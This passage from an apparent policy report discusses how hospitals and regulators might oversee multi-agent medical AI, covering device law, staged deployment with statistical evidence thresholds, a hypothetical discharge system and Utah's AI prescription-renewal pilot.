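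The law is less clear when a hospital combines the agents itself. Under European device law, a hospital can make a device for its own patients without review by a notified body, but it must show, among other things, that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. Under the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, can take on the provider's duties. US law is harder to apply because FDA has traditionally focused on companies that sell devices. A hospital planning to combine agents would be wise to ask FDA before using the combination on patients, since FDA invites such questions and has formal procedures for answering them.

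### Does fixed approval fit changing systems?

*Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues, 2025), a *Nature Medicine* commentary rather than a study of hospitals, argues that regulators need to move beyond static device rules and adopt more adaptive oversight. *Researchers present regulatory solutions for safe implementation of AI in medicine* (2025), an announcement from their research center, EKFZ for Digital Health, describes the problem as a growing mismatch between what autonomous agents can do and the device rules in the US and Europe.

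To get a medical device approved, a manufacturer states what it is for, tests it for that purpose and reports the results. This process works well for software that finds bleeding on brain scans, but less well for an agent that accepts any request in ordinary language, because the agent's uses are harder to list and test.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency recognizes that a product can change through its model, prompts, search methods, safeguards or orchestration logic, and that this makes its intended use harder to confine. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA considers it impractical to test every possible input. Many devices also run on another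 company's model, so errors can be hard to trace to their source.

Combining products makes the mismatch worse, even if every vendor follows its approved plan. Suppose the panel's scan agent examines 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease. It finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so half of the patients it flags are ill. The vendor then makes an update that its plan allows, and false alarms rise to 180, so only a third of flagged patients are ill (90 of 270). If the orchestrator still treats a flag as a 50% chance of disease, the panel will overdiagnose. Every vendor has still followed its plan, because no plan covers the orchestrator's assumption.

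On the opposing view, existing law already covers these systems. The FDA states in the discussion paper that its oversight applies to any generative AI product that meets the definition of a device. The agency expects to keep its existing risk-based approach, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It is already working with companies on such products. In 2026 it gave at least two tools that draft chest X-ray reports a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up development and review but does not authorize their sale.

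Hospitals that use AI agents still have legal duties to plan patients' discharges, protect their data and investigate mistakes. If a team of discharge agents sends a patient home without the follow-up she needs, the hospital cannot excuse the failure to Medicare by saying that no regulator had approved that combination of agents.

Companies disagree about how much new guidance they need. The chief executive of Aidoc, which makes one of the two X-ray tools, told MedTech Dive that guidance specific to generative AI would be helpful but not critical. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told the publication that companies willing to accept FDA regulation want more clarity. Aidoc is an established device company with experience of the approval process, so its view may not be typical of smaller firms that build agents.

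Existing law usually makes somebody responsible for each product and for the patient's care, as its defenders argue, but it is less clear about who must test the whole system before patients depend on it and again after each update. Device law answers that question reasonably well when one company sells the system, but a hospital that connects several products has a general duty of safety under US law and few specific instructions. The hospital may also lack the information it needs for testing unless its contracts require vendors to report changes.

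FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, contains 26 questions, including some on agentic systems. It is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. It also leaves open whether the approaches it discusses would need new legal powers. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the ideas for monitoring devices after sale might need them. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that FDA received hundreds of comments. The agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI and complete its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

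## Should oversight proceed in stages and differ by setting?

Under staged, setting-specific oversight, a hospital gives an agent system few permissions at first, then gradually widens or narrows them based on evidence from the setting where it uses the system. This approach suits errors that happen often enough to measure and that staff can undo. It is much weaker against rare, severe harms, because one hospital may need years to see enough cases. The evidence for this approach is mostly proposals and a simulation. The closest real example, a pilot in Utah, tests automated prescription renewals outside hospitals.

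### The argument and its missing premise

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent system's behavior depends on which agents it combines and on the workflow around them.
2. Both change after the hospital starts using the system.
3. Tests before use can't cover every combination.
4. Therefore, the system's permissions should follow continuing evidence from the setting where it works.

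The first premise is well supported for agents. In the Stanford study of abdominal pain, a team built from the best individual models did worse than most other teams. The evidence about settings is thinner. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, imagine someone telling a chatbot that a cartel is after them. Advice to contact the police would be sensible for most people, but it could reinforce the delusion of a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. Garcia and colleagues therefore propose "staged, reversible" deployment. Their example illustrates how the setting can matter, but it is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

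The second premise is hard to dispute, because a hospital's patients, drugs and staff change even if its vendor never replaces the model.

The third premise is true, since five agents with three versions each can form 243 combinations, and nobody will test them all on every ward. But engineers rarely test every possible combination in other systems either, and most untested ones may behave much like similar combinations that have been tested. The premise matters only if some untested combinations cause serious failures, which the Stanford result suggests is possible.

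Even if all three premises are true, they justify oversight in stages only if the hospital can collect reliable evidence during use without exposing patients to unacceptable risk. If it can't, they equally support leaving the system switched off. The case for stages therefore depends on how much a hospital can learn from its own patients.

### How many harm-free cases are enough?

Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret a run of cases without harm. If a system causes harm in a proportion p of cases, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So after 100 cases without harm, a hospital can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases without harm.

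| Harm-free cases | Harm rate they still allow | Time at 400 discharges a month | Time at 40 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 week | 2.5 months |
| 300 | 1% | 3 weeks | 7.5 months |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.5 months | 2 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7.5 months | 6 years |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | More than 60 years | More than 600 years |

These numbers are optimistic because they assume that reviewers notice every harm, that future patients resemble past ones and that the system doesn't change. If reviewers notice only 60% of harms, the true rate of harm could still be about 1 in 600 after 3,000 cases with no detected harm. If the vendor replaces the model after 2,000 cases, the hospital can't simply add the next 1,000 to the same total.

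A good system can also fail the test. If a system causes harm in 1 of every 3,000 cases, its rate is a third of the 1-in-1,000 limit, yet it has a 63% chance of causing at least one harm during the 3,000 test cases. After one harm, the hospital would need about 4,700 cases in total to show with the same confidence that the rate is below the limit.

If a nurse checks every action the agents take and no patient is harmed, that result reflects the combined work of the nurse and the agents, so it is weak evidence of what would happen without her. A hospital that plans to remove her check has to count the dangerous errors in the agents' output before she corrects them, rather than the harms that reach patients.

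### What the published frameworks offer

Most frameworks set the level of oversight by how much harm a tool could do. Xu and colleagues use four risk tiers, R0 to R3, and put administrative agents in R0, which they describe as having low direct impact on patient safety. *Large language models in healthcare* has three tiers, with administrative drafting at the bottom, drafts that need a clinician's signature in the middle, and systems that influence diagnosis or treatment at the top. Tiers help a hospital decide how closely to examine a tool before using it, but they are less useful for deciding what to do after six months of good or bad results.

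Some frameworks also recommend adopting AI in stages. MedJUDGE, from *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), covers AI that grades the output of other AI. It recommends that institutions start with low-risk uses and move to riskier ones only after meeting the framework's requirements at each level. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which covers agents in any industry, recommends a staged rollout with procedures for going back to an earlier version.

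The lifecycle approach that Joyce and colleagues developed at the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy is the most practical guide to who does what. One team introduces the tool and must include someone who knows the clinical workflow and someone who knows the technology. A second team, preferably with no members in common, reviews the first team's plan. The plan sets safety measures and thresholds, specifies when to pause the tool, and describes how staff will work without it. A change to the tool can trigger a new review. When a responsible person leaves, the hospital must reassign their role.

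In more general guidance, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) tells hospital leaders to ask vendors for known failures, define what counts as an AI-related safety event, and compare the tool's real performance with the vendor's figures. AHRQ draws a parallel with aviation, where autopilots turned pilots into supervisors in the 1970s and 1980s and at first led to missed warnings, excessive trust and lost skills. The guidance has no stages of permission, so a hospital that followed all of it would still have to decide when an agent may act alone.

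Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, deal directly with hospitals that run many agents. Their framework has five layers:

- a registry that names an owner for every agent
- a layer that coordinates agents and settles conflicts between them
- limits on the patient data and memory that agents can use
- rules that the software enforces during use, with triggers that shut an agent down
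- a process for retiring agents and removing their access

The framework was tested only in a simulation of three imaginary healthcare organizations over six months. It cut incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance, but the probabilities of incidents and the rates at which each kind of governance would detect them were assumed, so the simulation shows what would follow from those assumptions. Its most useful result may be that a hospital lost about 80% of the benefit if it began to adopt the framework and then stalled.

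*ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a protocol for AI in immersive psychotherapy, adjusts oversight to the setting more explicitly than any of these frameworks. It scores seven factors from 0 to 3, including the AI's autonomy, gaps in staff skills, and shortages of money and people. A total of 7 or less calls for the lightest oversight, 8 to 13 for the middle tier, and 14 or more for the strictest. If a tool scored 6 on the five factors other than skills and resources, a clinic with trained staff and a dedicated budget would add no points and could use the lightest oversight. Major gaps in both would add 6 points, and the total of 12 would put the same tool in the middle tier.

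Hospitals have tried parts of the lifecycle approach. Duke Health names a clinical owner and a technical owner for each AI tool and has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. Bryan Health has five groups of specialists, each with a 12-question assessment, and a central group decides which proposed tools need all five reviews. Bryan Health is still working out how to monitor tools after introducing them. Joyce and colleagues describe how these arrangements work but don't measure whether they have made patients safer.

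### Do administrative agents belong in the lowest tier?

*Navigating Healthcare AI Governance* puts automated appointment reminders in the lowest of its five tiers, as tools with "negligible patient impact". This is reasonable, since a patient who doesn't get a reminder still has the appointment. Many other administrative agents belong in that tier too, but an agent that can move or cancel appointments does not, because an appointment can matter as much as a prescription.

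Suppose an agent handles 2,000 appointments a month and wrongly postpones 1% of them by six weeks. Most of those 20 patients will be annoyed but unharmed. But if one appointment in 20 is an urgent referral for suspected cancer, about one patient a month will wait six weeks longer for a diagnosis. An accuracy of 99% sounds excellent for office work, and perhaps nobody will connect the late diagnosis with the scheduling software.

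Classifying each action separately would be better than putting every scheduling agent in a high tier, which would waste staff time on routine eye tests. The classification would depend on the worst harm the action could do, how soon someone would notice, and whether staff could still undo the harm by then. The same agent could then move annual check-ups on its own but need approval to postpone an urgent referral. The hospital would have to make sure that the referral's urgency reached the scheduling system, because an agent can't treat a referral as urgent if the doctor noted the urgency only in a letter.

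### A discharge system in four stages

Suppose a hospital with 400 discharges a month wants to introduce the discharge team from the earlier legal example, whose agents draft the summary, propose follow-up care, book it and message the patient. Here, a dangerous error is one that could seriously harm a patient if nobody corrected it, such as leaving out a blood test for someone starting a blood thinner.

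| Stage | What the agents may do | Evidence needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Silent testing | Process real discharges without showing staff the results | 300 cases with no dangerous errors |
| Drafts | Show staff a summary and follow-up plan, which they can edit or ignore | 1,000 more cases with no dangerous errors |
| Approved actions | Book appointments and send messages after a nurse approves each one | 3,000 more cases with no dangerous errors |
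| Limited independent action | Book routine follow-up that a doctor has already ordered | Acceptable results in a random sample of 100 actions every week |

At 400 discharges a month, the first three stages would take almost 11 months even if everything went well. A hospital could use a looser limit for routine bookings, but it should choose the limit before it sees the results.

In silent testing, a reviewer lists the follow-up each patient needs before looking at the agents' plan, so the plan doesn't influence the list. The hospital can also use that list to measure how often its own staff miss something, which gives it a fair standard for judging the agents. Silent testing can't show how staff will react to the system, so the hospital would start measuring how long staff take to check a draft and how many planted errors they notice in the drafts stage, when those reactions can be observed.

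The hospital would count errors separately for each ward and patient group, and would also track missed appointments and patients' unplanned returns. These last two figures change for many reasons, so they are better for spotting a problem than for proving that the agents caused it.

The last stage has two stopping rules. Independent action stops at once if an agent acts outside its permissions or may have contributed to serious harm. It also stops if the weekly sample contains four or more errors of any kind, such as a booking at the wrong clinic. If the true error rate is an acceptable 1%, the second rule will cause a false alarm in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the rate rises to 5%, the rule has about a 74% chance of triggering in the first week.

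The senior nurse on duty can stop the system without asking anyone, so stopping it is easy even at 2 a.m. Restarting is deliberately slow because only the governance team can approve it, and none of its members run the system. While the system is off, staff need to book follow-up by hand, so the hospital has to keep enough people who know how and let them practice.

Some changes send the system back to an earlier stage even if nothing has gone wrong:

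- After a new model or new instructions, it returns to silent testing.
- On a new ward, it starts again with drafts, while other wards continue as before.
- If it gains a new function, a nurse approves every use of that function.
- If it fails the weekly check, a nurse approves every booking until the hospital has found the cause and tested a correction.

Some functions never reach the last stage. A nurse has to approve every message that tells a patient to start or stop a drug, because a mistake could do serious harm before anyone noticed.

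### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, Utah has been testing staged oversight of an AI from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI to do this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot covers one AI system and patients outside hospitals, so it tests staging more than multi-agent systems.

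The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's letter *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases for a pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards. In the third, the AI renews prescriptions semi-autonomously and doctors check a random sample. The AI may not start a prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs in any phase. The state can modify or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks.

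The letter requires "consistent safety" before the second phase but gives no number of cases. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead describes review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. By the rule of three, if 250 cases pass without a serious error, the serious error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If the 250 cover all 190 drugs together, many drugs will have had only one or two cases, and the rate for one of them could be much higher.

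After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The reported disagreements between the AI and the doctors carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found possible weaknesses to deliberate manipulation by users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

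In May, while the pilot was still in its first phase, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed a prescription that the reviewing doctor would not have. The AI passed the other 28% to a doctor, and reviewers judged 69% of these escalations appropriate, TechTarget reports. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

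Because a doctor approved every renewal, the disagreements are better evidence about the later phases than the absence of serious incidents is. They also show the value of evidence from the actual task. Before the pilot, Doctronic told regulators that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Urgent care differs from prescription renewal, and the two measures may not be comparable, but the earlier figure would have been a poor basis for skipping the first phase.

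In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter recommending that Utah suspend the pilot. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed tighter limits in response to concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards. Doctronic would have to drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause from its terms of service stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

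These proposals are encouraging because officials moved to narrow the AI's permissions before anyone had reported serious harm. But the office that approved the pilot also decides whether it continues, and the medical board can only advise. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the experiment included pilots by four companies, and Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health had signed on. This expansion suggests interest, but it doesn't show that any system is safe enough for the last phase.

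### Approval first, bans and lighter rules

Some critics would require approval before any use on patients. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every such proposal before it started, and objected that the state had not consulted the board. The state replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot. Advance approval gives every patient the same minimum protection, has an outsider examine the evidence, and prevents obviously bad products from being tested on patients. Its weakness is that the reviewer sees a product before the hospital connects it to anything else. A hospital can combine approval with staged oversight by requiring approval before silent testing and local evidence before each later stage.

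Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026), in *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems*, would ban independent action altogether wherever safety is critical and require a person to review the advice. They work for a vendor and tested their design mainly on synthetic patient data, but a statistical argument strongly supports their position. If an error could kill a patient, a hospital might want to show that it happens in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases. By the rule of three, that would take about 300,000 cases without such an error, or more than 60 years at 400 cases a month. Local stages cannot produce this evidence, so a hospital that removed the human check would be guessing that the error was rare enough.

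A ban does more harm when the human check is weak. The Utah board argued that each refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, but the Utah office points out that in ordinary primary care, a covering doctor often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. If agents eventually made fewer dangerous errors than doctors working this way, a permanent ban would harm patients. A ban should therefore have a review date, and evidence from many hospitals could justify lifting it.

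The same comparison with ordinary care can also support lighter rules. The Utah office considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's full health record. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people who need the service most. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without seeing a full record. The office instead recommended requiring Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and to record the reason if they decline both.

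The office is right to compare the AI with the care patients actually get. It concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors have information the AI lacks, such as what they learn by talking to the patient in person, and that long-term records matter most in the chronic conditions the pilot covers. Its estimate of the possible benefit is less convincing. It links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed, but many people forget their pills or can't afford them, and faster renewals would not solve either problem. The pilot could show how much renewals help, but only once the state measures their effect.

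### Small hospitals, endless pilots and shared evidence

The most serious objection to staged oversight is that small hospitals can't carry it out. A hospital with 40 discharges a month would need more than six years to collect 3,000 cases, and the vendor would almost certainly change the system before then. The hospital may also have nobody to review the cases. Joyce and colleagues warn of an "AI divide" in which communities with fewer resources fall behind. Under a scheme like the psychotherapy protocol, those hospitals would also need the closest oversight.

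A small hospital can reduce the cost by stopping at an earlier stage. If agents draft discharge plans and a nurse approves every action, the hospital gets some of the benefit without having to prove that the agents are safe to act on their own. It can still run the agents silently on 100 cases to look for common problems, such as bookings at a clinic that has closed. An error that affects 5% of patients has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 100 cases. For rarer errors, the hospital has to rely on evidence from elsewhere.

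Staging also means that the same system may act alone at one hospital and need approval at another. This can be fair, because the second hospital may have sicker patients or fewer staff to notice mistakes, but it is unfair if a hospital skips stages to save money. Regulators could prevent that by requiring every hospital, at a minimum, to record each agent's actions, name a person who can stop the agent, and report serious harm.

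Pilots can also continue indefinitely. A hospital may keep calling a system a pilot to avoid a full review, or keep staff checking every action long after the evidence is good enough to stop. Utah limits its special permissions to between one and three years. A hospital could likewise set a date for each stage, on which the governance team must move the system forward, move it back or switch it off. The team could extend a stage only by stating a reason and setting a new date.

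The last objection is that hospitals don't share what they learn. Hospitals may fear that a published error will be used against them in a lawsuit, and vendors have little reason to advertise failures. Joyce and colleagues suggest legal protection for hospitals that report AI safety problems, and payment incentives for good monitoring. They also describe an existing registry in which the American College of Radiology automatically collects results from certain AI tools, reports back to each hospital and looks for wider trends.

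Sharing results between hospitals is less useful if behavior depends on the combination of agents and the local workflow, because one hospital's results may not apply to another. Pooled data would quickly expose a model that misreads scanned blood tests everywhere, but the average would hide an error caused by one hospital's clinic calendar. Hospitals would therefore have to report the versions of the agents, their permissions, the type of ward and how closely staff checked the output. Without those details, 3,000 harm-free cases from 30 hospitals could be 100 cases each of 30 different systems, any one of which might still harm up to 3% of its patients.
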